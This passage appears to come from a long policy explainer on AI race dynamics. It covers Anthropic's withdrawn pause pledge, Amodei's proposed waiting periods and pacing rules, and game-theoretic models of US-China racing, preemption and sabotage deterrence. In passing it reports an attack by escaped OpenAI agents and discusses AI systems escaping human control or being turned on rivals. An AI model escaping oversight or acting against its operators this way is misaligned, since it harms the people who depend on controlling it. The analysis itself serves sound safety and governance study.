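The largest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME magazine that stopping Anthropic's model training while competitors continued would not help anyone. The company argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It also said that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had become less interested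 in regulation, and that no company could meet some of the higher security requirements without outside help.

The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still commits Anthropic to delay if it is well ahead, until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk or until it loses its lead. How much this commitment helps therefore depends on the size of the lead. CA23 thinks Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for safety research, but expects that lead to be less than a month.

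The practices that spread most easily were writing policies, testing models and reporting on them, none of which sets a developer back much in the race. A promise to stop regardless of what rivals did could have set a developer back the most, and the first company to make it has withdrawn it.

### What Amodei would put into law

Amodei no longer expects the race to the top to be enough by itself. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought developers would have had no good use for the time. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how training goes wrong.

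Two developments persuaded him to call for a slowdown. AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably, and that summer's attack by escaped OpenAI agents convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. In the September essay, he estimates that developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities and spent it on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend).

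Since one company cannot slow the others, he turns to legislation. In June he had already called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November essay sets out five principles, most of which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes at length:

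1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test every frontier model.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors with access like an employee's check that a company's safety practices work as described.
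4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Developers observe a waiting period before they use a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing.** Once models pass set levels of capability, developers may not train or release them unless safety and security have improved to match, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

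The fourth and newest principle is a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to make future models more capable. It would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei points out that developers have used AI for years to filter training data or make chips run more efficiently, so a ban on using AI in research would be hard to define. A waiting period avoids this problem by limiting when developers may use a model. The rule as Amodei describes it would not stop anyone from using the new model for safety research during that time.

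He also wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas, and he would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules.

Anthropic had been asking Congress for less than this. In October the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some of what the company ultimately wants. In a post reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he explained that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that his team was still working out whether they could become law.

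### How much time Anthropic's own steps would buy

Anthropic has adopted a smaller version of the waiting period on its own. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if its safety and security were still not good enough in January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). In the meantime, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It moved more than 100 technical employees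 from teams that advance the frontier to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's starting figures, estimated how far each measure would delay two milestones: an AI that fully automates AI research, and one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

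| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide distributions. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The 14-day figures depend on the wait staying in force throughout the period of rapid progress.

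In the same model, postponing the training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A reader called Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs and would spend the time refining models it had already pretrained. In another comment, RogerDearnaley pointed out that the delay is only one of several sacrifices, including moving researchers from capability work to safety. Moving them is probably better evidence of sincerity than the delay, because they are no longer making models more capable.

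These delays are short by Amodei's own standard. He hoped for an extra year or two, and on these projections even the legal waiting period would add less than half a year. A delay at Anthropic also postpones dangerous AI only if no rival builds it first. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of what Anthropic gives up, but not of how much safer the delay makes anyone.

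### What a much larger sacrifice would achieve

Gan's model, in which three racing developers face a 75% probability of catastrophe, gives a rough idea of what one of them could achieve by slowing down far more. The table shows what happens if one developer cuts the share of computing power it spends on capability research from 50% to a lower level, and compares this with a rule that holds all three to that level.

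| Share chosen by the restrained developer | Rivals' share in response | Probability of catastrophe, one restrained | Probability of catastrophe, all restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A developer that acts alone achieves only 27% to 30% of the common rule's benefit and can ruin itself. By Gan's formulas, a company that almost stops would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from 33% to roughly 1%.

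Yet a fall from 75% to 57% is a large benefit for everyone else, which counts against the claim that stopping alone helps nobody. Most of the fall comes from assuming that each of the three developers creates a third of the total hazard, so that almost a third of it disappears when one nearly stops. That alone would bring the probability down to about 61%, even if the rivals did not slow down. Amodei would dispute the assumption on the grounds that a developer more careful than its rivals creates less than a third of the hazard. A critic could answer that Anthropic creates more than a third, because its progress pushes the others to move faster.

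Rivals could also speed up when one developer slows down. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, but an extra month of speed also improves its chances by more. When one of three developers slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each survivor keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan sets the ratio at exactly three, so the first small step has no effect on rivals. With four developers, the ratio would have to exceed eight for rivals to slow down, which makes them more likely to speed up.

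The model leaves out the race to the top, because each developer devotes a fixed share of its computing power to safety and developers don't copy each other. But one of Gan's variations shows what a very successful race to the top might achieve. If all three developers devoted 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 54%, even though they would respond by racing faster. Persuading every rival to devote five times as much to safety would therefore do slightly more good than one company nearly stopping. Either would leave the probability far above the 6% achieved under the common rule, so on these figures staying at the front makes most sense as a way to obtain such a rule.

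### The case against Anthropic

The broadest protest, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, charges that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". More than 1,000 people had signed it within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

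*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's three charges against Anthropic: it presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories range from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. They can agree that Anthropic does not deserve its reputation for safety, but they are unlikely to agree on what the company should do instead.

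People who know the industry from the inside have made narrower criticisms. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Amodei relies on developers competing for the people who care most about safety. If those people refuse to work for any frontier developer, that competition ends, and the remaining staff may be less inclined to object when a company cuts corners. On the other hand, a company that cannot hire such people has a new reason to change, and those who leave can advise governments or inspect the companies from outside.

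Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects to the conditions that Anthropic attaches to its restraint. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer. He calculates that humanity gains 84 days if six more generations of Claude separate us from the point of no return and all progress stops during each 14-day wait. This is deliberately generous, at about three times the AI Futures Project's estimate for the last of its milestones. His main point is the moral one that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

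Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and questions whether the industry should police itself. The November proposals partly address this concern, because they would give the government power over training as well as release.

Amodei answers the charge of hypocrisy by pointing to Anthropic's record. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. In the November essay he admits to many mistakes but says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead. He responds to the charge that Anthropic races to be first by saying that the race to the top means setting an example that the market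 then rewards. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Häggström and Amodei therefore agree that a developer should stop under some conditions, but disagree about whether those conditions already hold. Anthropic's staff acknowledge the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, has put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judges current models to be low-risk. Anyone who thinks careful engineering can remove most of that risk has a strong reason to want the most careful company at the front. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic a good company for problems that careful engineering can solve, but if the problems go well beyond what its methods can solve, he thinks "things look rather grim for everyone". The whole strategy depends on Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks very small being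 true.

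## The view that slowing down would hand the lead to China

An American law would not bind developers in China, and some people think this alone rules out a slowdown. They argue that the first country to build superintelligence will gain lasting military and economic power over all others, and that China will keep trying to be first. They conclude that any American slowdown longer than America's lead would hand that power to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

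This view is close to the US government's position. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but warned that losing the edge over China would threaten national security.

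The last of the three steps in Amodei's September plan is for democratic governments to work with authoritarian ones, including China's, "to the extent this is possible", as Cheng (2026) explains in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. But under the plan, companies in democratic countries would also agree on limits among themselves, and critics expect China to carry on regardless.

### Why coming first might be decisive

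Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, first set out the view in full in June 2024, in a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a country that fell behind on superintelligence could not make up for it with other weapons, as it could if it fell behind on stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles. He says superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working on every weapon at once, who might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

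Aschenbrenner's main analogy is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition was no larger, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves very quickly.

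Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample, since they allow a weaker state to deter a stronger one. Aschenbrenner expects this deterrence to stop working, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. This is one of the most speculative steps in the argument, and also one of the most important, because either China or the United States could live with coming second if it kept a working deterrent.

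Aschenbrenner also thinks the result could be permanent. Dictators have always had to fear coups and uprisings, but a ruler with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would not. He writes that he does not know what the CCP intends and would rather not depend on its goodwill.

He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that feared superintelligence would also see how much it stood to gain by winning. Arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheated with a secret crash programme could win the race.

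### When two countries should accelerate

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this argument as a game between two countries. They work at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and present the model as neutral between racing and restraint. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates and puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, war and loss of control.

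By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that fails to keep up has a 25% chance of winning. The left side is then 2. The table shows one country's payoff when the danger is below 2 and when it is above 2.

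| Choices | Payoff if the danger c is 1 | Payoff if the danger c is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

With a danger of 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. With a danger of 3, they are in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. In that case, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

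In the model, B is the value of coming second, so the belief that second place is intolerable can be represented by a negative B. RAND assumes that B is positive, but the condition also works for negative values. If B is −6, the gain from accelerating alone rises from 2 to 4, and a danger of 3 is no longer enough to make restraint stable. Two people who agree about the danger of AI can therefore disagree about racing if one of them is more afraid of a Chinese victory.

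In a second version of the game, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and a country can punish a rival that accelerates by accelerating permanently. This makes restraint possible even in the prisoner's dilemma. If the danger is 1 and the countries earn the same at either pace before AGI arrives, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 50%. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice and respond to a rival's acceleration. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI approaches, and easier if inspectors can detect cheating quickly.

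The RAND researchers do not estimate any of these quantities for the real race. They assume that both governments agree on them and that one country's acceleration creates the whole danger. Their model favors racing only if one already believes that the first-mover advantage outweighs the risk. Even then, both countries get a payoff of 5 when they could have had 6.

### Why a state might launch a system it believes unsafe

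*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, a state may launch an AI that it expects to do itself more harm than good. Let π be the chance that the AI is safe, V its value to the winner if it is safe, I the cost of launching it, and D the damage that each state suffers if it is not. The loser gets no share of the prize. A state's expected payoffs are:

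- **If it launches first:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **If its rival launches first:** −(1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison. Launching first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however terrible the catastrophe would be. But launching has a positive expected value only if πV also covers the expected damage. Between these two thresholds lies what Tan calls the "suicide region":

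I/π < V < (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, launching lowers a state's payoff by 8, and a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 400. States then launch at an expected loss when the prize is worth between 10 and 110. If it is worth 50, a state can expect −48 from launching and −80 from letting its rival launch. Doubling the damage from a catastrophe changes these payoffs to −128 and −160, so launching is still better by 32. It also raises the upper limit from 110 to 210, so greater danger leads states to launch at an expected loss in more cases.

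Holding back in the AI race differs from holding back a nuclear first strike because it does not protect anyone from a rival's unsafe AI. A state that refrains from a first strike can normally expect to survive, so the more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more reason it has to wait.

A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has a further reason to launch. If it thinks the rival's AI has only a 70% chance of being safe, its expected payoff from letting the rival go first is −120, and its preference for launching grows from 32 to 72. Tan calls the extra 40 a "saviour premium". The premium grows with the damage an unsafe AI would do, so the state most worried about catastrophe can have the strongest motive to hurry. Anthropic's argument for staying at the front of AI development has the same form.

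The result depends on each state comparing its own launch with its rival's. If neither launched, each would get 0, which is better than −48. The model therefore describes two states that are each convinced the other is about to launch. Tan similarly notes that RAND's paper studies whether to race, while the suicide region arises in a race already under way.

Sharing the prize would remove the region, but in this example the loser would have to receive about 48% of the prize. Reliable monitoring would also help if the rival were far behind, because the leader would know it could wait. If the two were close, though, monitoring could set off a final sprint.

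### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who argue for racing often fail to distinguish three claims: that China is racing for superintelligence, that coming second would be intolerable, and that export controls can preserve the American lead.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the CCP would make an extraordinary effort once it understood what AI was becoming, and he wanted the United States to plan for that. He did not say that China was already racing for superintelligence. More recent writers point to what Chinese companies have already done. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model (which anybody can download and modify) that the rest of the world builds on. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded its Qwen models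 three billion times in six months. Leavy fears that Amodei's plan would cripple American open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

That is good evidence that China competes for users, but it doesn't show that China is racing for superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues mention signs that China may care more about spreading AI widely than about building the most advanced models. If so, a US slowdown could cause American companies to lose customers abroad without giving China a decisive weapon.

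Whether second place is intolerable depends on how fast AI improves and on what a country can do with a short lead. A follower that keeps its nuclear deterrent has time to catch up, and RAND's researchers note that it may even benefit from the leader's work. If second place did leave a country helpless, the leader would be in danger too, because the country about to lose would have a strong reason to attack first. Aschenbrenner accepts this and expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. Once an American victory is certain, he would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

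On export controls, Aschenbrenner is less confident than one might expect from somebody who calls them "a huge deal". He gives three reasons why limits on chip sales might not hold China back:

- **China can make adequate chips.** In 2024 he judged Huawei's best AI chip to be only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. Manufacturing accounts for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips for 50% to 60% of the cost of a data centre. On those figures, tripling the cost of making the chips would add at most about a quarter to the cost of the data centre. He left open how many such chips China could produce.
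- **Electricity may matter more than chips.** He expected power to be the tightest limit on the largest data centres, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.
- **China can steal the rest.** American algorithms might be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but a spy could pass on the essentials in an hour's phone call. A thief who copied a finished model would not need to train one at all.

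In Aschenbrenner's view, export controls can preserve a lead only if American developers also protect their secrets, and in 2024 he thought they were handing those secrets to the CCP "on a silver platter". Moving faster does not help a country if its rival can copy each new model. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that export controls have since loosened and commercial deals have increased, contrary to the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Someone who thinks winning means supplying the technology everyone uses might welcome these changes, but someone who thinks it means reaching superintelligence first should oppose them.

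The claim about export controls also weakens the case against slowing down. If the controls work, the American lead is longer, and the United States can give up more of it for safety. Amodei's legal waiting period is likely to cause a delay of a few months, which would be a small part of a two-year lead. But Chinese developers are only months behind, so a wait that applied only to American companies could use up much of the lead.

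### What the policy asks for

People who hold this view support building data centres and power plants quickly, restricting the sale of advanced chips to China, and avoiding domestic rules that would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. Trump has kept supporting new data centres even as politicians in both parties avoid them and many towns try to block them.

Supporters of this view disagree about how much the government should do. Aschenbrenner wants developers to work with the military and the intelligence agencies under much tighter security, and he wants the government to eventually take over the leading developers. David Sacks, who stepped down as AI czar in March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wants the government to do far less. When Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a slowdown, Sacks told them to go ahead by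 themselves. In a post that Superville and Tang quote, he wrote that the simplest way to avoid superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it".

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks rejected two things the companies wanted from the government: a system of government approval for new models, and an exemption from competition law, which he said would let them "form a cartel". He thinks market pressure and product liability already discipline developers. His objection is mainly to regulatory capture. His invitation to slow down is hard to reconcile with the argument about China, since a voluntary slowdown would erode the lead just as surely as a compulsory one. The invitation makes more sense as a challenge to the companies' sincerity.

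### How supporters answer the risk of losing control

Trump answers that the danger is exaggerated. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. But Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that the call to slow down came from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which build most of the American models in the race. These companies have a commercial interest in winning, so their warnings are harder to dismiss than an outsider's.

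Sacks relies on liability, but a large enough catastrophe would leave no one to pay damages. To address this, Tan proposes making developers deposit money before they launch and forfeit it if they launch without an independent safety certificate. That could work within one country, but someone would have to issue the certificates, which comes close to the approval system Sacks rejects. The United States and China have no common regulator that could collect the deposit.

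Others accept that the danger is real and still put victory first. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, calls on the "Free World" to win the race while averting the existential risks that any winner would still face. *Situational Awareness* describes controlling AI far smarter than people as an unsolved but solvable problem, though failure "could easily be catastrophic". Dubach thinks later research on deceptive behaviour in AI models has weakened this optimism.

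Aschenbrenner's plan is to get far enough ahead to slow down when it matters. The leader might pause for six months while progress is fastest, or move a large share of its computing power to safety research. He and Amodei therefore disagree less about whether to slow down than about when. The plan requires a leader that recognises the right moment and is willing to give up some of its lead just when another month of progress seems most valuable.

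It also requires a large lead. Aschenbrenner had about two years in mind, and he warned that with only two months the United States would race through the dangerous period with "no margin at all for safety". The present gap is a matter of months, which is closer to the two-month case.

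## The view that racing defeats its own purpose

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race because he thinks superintelligence would let its owner dominate every other state. A fourth group of thinkers agrees that it would, and concludes from this that nobody should race. In their view, a state that tries to build superintelligence gives its rivals a reason to stop it by force. The state may also lose control of the AI, and even if it keeps control, a few people at the top could use the AI against their own country.

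### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme to acquire AGI, on the model of the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bomb. A month later Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that such a project would defeat itself. They do not try to prove that superintelligence would be decisive or that governments are rational. They borrow both assumptions from the advocates of racing and work out what follows:

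1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage over all others, including nuclear powers.
2. States act rationally, put their own survival first, and know that the first premise is true.
3. A state that sees a rival close to superintelligence therefore has reason to attack the project before the rival can finish it.
4. An AI that can defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control.
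5. The few people who command such an AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

If all five hold, a state that races in order to survive endangers its own survival.

All three dangers depend on the first premise. If superintelligence gave no decisive advantage, rivals would have much less reason to attack, and a state might well survive losing control of its AI. Advocates of racing cannot avoid the conclusion by rejecting this premise, because it is also their reason for racing. The argument doesn't apply to people who want to stay ahead for ordinary commercial or technological reasons, and Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

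The premise is also hard to meet, because superintelligence would have to both increase military power suddenly and defeat nuclear retaliation. Rivals could match or interrupt a gradual increase. But a sudden increase also makes AI harder to control. Methods that restrain one generation of AI may fail on a system many times more capable, and a fast rise leaves little time to invent new ones. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall, and claim only that it is more likely in the kind of world where racing would make sense.

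On this view, a state could race without a serious risk of war under three conditions. Its rivals might not have recognized what superintelligence means, but then it would have nobody to race against. It might hide the project, which is hard when the work needs vast amounts of electricity, chips and staff. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, which requires a race so close that neither side has time for safety. Spying adds a further problem, because the state loses its lead if rivals can steal the research, but preventing theft gives them more reason to attack.

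The fifth step is a reply to people who want America to win for the sake of democracy. A free country wants its soldiers to refuse unlawful orders, and an AI that replaced them would need principles that override its operators' instructions. Working out those principles requires legal thinking, political philosophy and public oversight, but a race pushes the project to move quickly and in secret.

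### How likely a rival is to attack

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing but give several reasons to doubt it would start a war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself very quickly. A race would also raise the stakes in any crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

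Most of these doubts concern the second premise, that governments understand the stakes. A government may recognize the advantage of winning but not the dangers of AI. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and also that the dangers are exaggerated. A leader who believes both has a reason to race, and perhaps to strike at a rival who is winning, but no fear of his own AI to make him hold back.

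Some scholars reject the link between racing and war. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If Fearon is right, the first premise is false, which also undermines much of the military case for racing.

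### When restraint serves a state's own interest

States can be afraid to leave a race even when it is self-defeating. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back if an agreement reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

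Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. The threshold is this low because they made mutual restraint worth five times as much as racing alone. In the RAND example with a danger of 3, where the payoffs are closer together, a state had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back.

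Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive the payoffs from a model instead of choosing them. Each of two states either pauses or races:

- **Risk.** A pausing state takes full precautions, so if it wins, its AI is safe. If a racing state wins, its AI causes a catastrophe with a probability of 15%, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers.
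- **Speed.** Two equal states have a 50% chance each if they make the same choice. A state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time.
- **Prize.** A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- **Catastrophe.** Losing control of the AI costs both states C. A value of 3 means that the catastrophe is three times as bad as victory is good.

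Let s be the chance that a racing winner keeps its AI safe (0.85), and let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Let σ be the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (0.1), and let B = (1 − s)/σ. A state does best to answer a pause with a pause if

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1.

It does best to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW(1 − P)(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

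For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest, the thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. The table gives one state's payoff for values below, between and above them.

| Choices | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Its rival races alone | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 3, a state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.33, compared with 0.50 if it had paused. It wins 82% of the time and otherwise gets nothing. If it wins, it gains 1 with a probability of 85% and loses 3 with a probability of 15%, which averages 0.40.

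When C is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 10, pausing is always better. In between, they are in a stag hunt. When C is 3, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to pause. When C is 2, that threshold rises to 79%.

Making victory less valuable lowers both thresholds. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, they fall to 0.81 and 5.91. Greater uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also lowers them, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. Doubling σ lowers the thresholds to 0.76 and 2.16.

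When one state is ahead, the follower is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose one state's lead gives it a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader will match a pause once C reaches 0.39, but the follower will do so only once C reaches 2.79. Below that level the follower races, so the leader races too. If the lead is twice as large, the leader pauses when C is between 1.35 and 3.56, even though the follower is racing to overtake it. In today's race the follower is China, so the model gives some support to Americans who doubt that China would stop. It also suggests that a deal has to offer the follower more than the leader.

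The model defines a "pause" generously, because when both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence safely. This is closer to perfectly careful development than to a ban, under which neither state would get superintelligence for years. Each state also chooses only once, so neither can respond if the other breaks its word.

The result depends most on how large governments believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived C is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so growing public concern has not reliably changed what the American government does. If a government thinks that losing control of AI would be no worse than total defeat, C is 0, and the government will race in a winner-takes-all contest between equals.

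### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry about officials who think this way. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect some governments would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They predict that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would typically end in "extreme escalation".

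"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes using the threat of attack as a safeguard. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other. If one state makes a bid for dominance, its rivals' survival is in danger whether the state loses control of its AI or keeps control and threatens them itself. The rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds. A government that expects this has little to gain from trying, because it would spend a fortune on an AI that its rivals would never let it finish.

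According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), deterrence of this kind requires clear red lines that states can monitor, and both the ability and the will to act when a rival crosses one. Security at AI projects would have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the AI but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage the projects. A state might quietly corrupt a training run, but bombing a data centre would be a dramatic escalation, and most historical sabotage took place in wartime.

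The hardest part is knowing when to strike, because from outside, a data centre where AI is rapidly improving itself may look much like one that serves customers. Striking early risks war over a danger that may not exist, but by the time a state has proof, its rival may have already finished or copied the model to other sites. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a winner-takes-all prize leads states to race instead of settling into the expected stalemate, with the same incentive to launch first that Tan models.

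Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more favourable to deterrence. They agree that it works only if governments believe they face a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. They also expect it to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep bringing dangerous AI within reach. It may encourage states to build AI that strongly favours its owner and polices rivals, which could make the AI more inclined to seek power. But racing risks war too, and deterrence at least buys time for safety research. This is a reason to use the threat of sabotage to support an agreement rather than rely on it alone.

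### Pause first, then seek a deal

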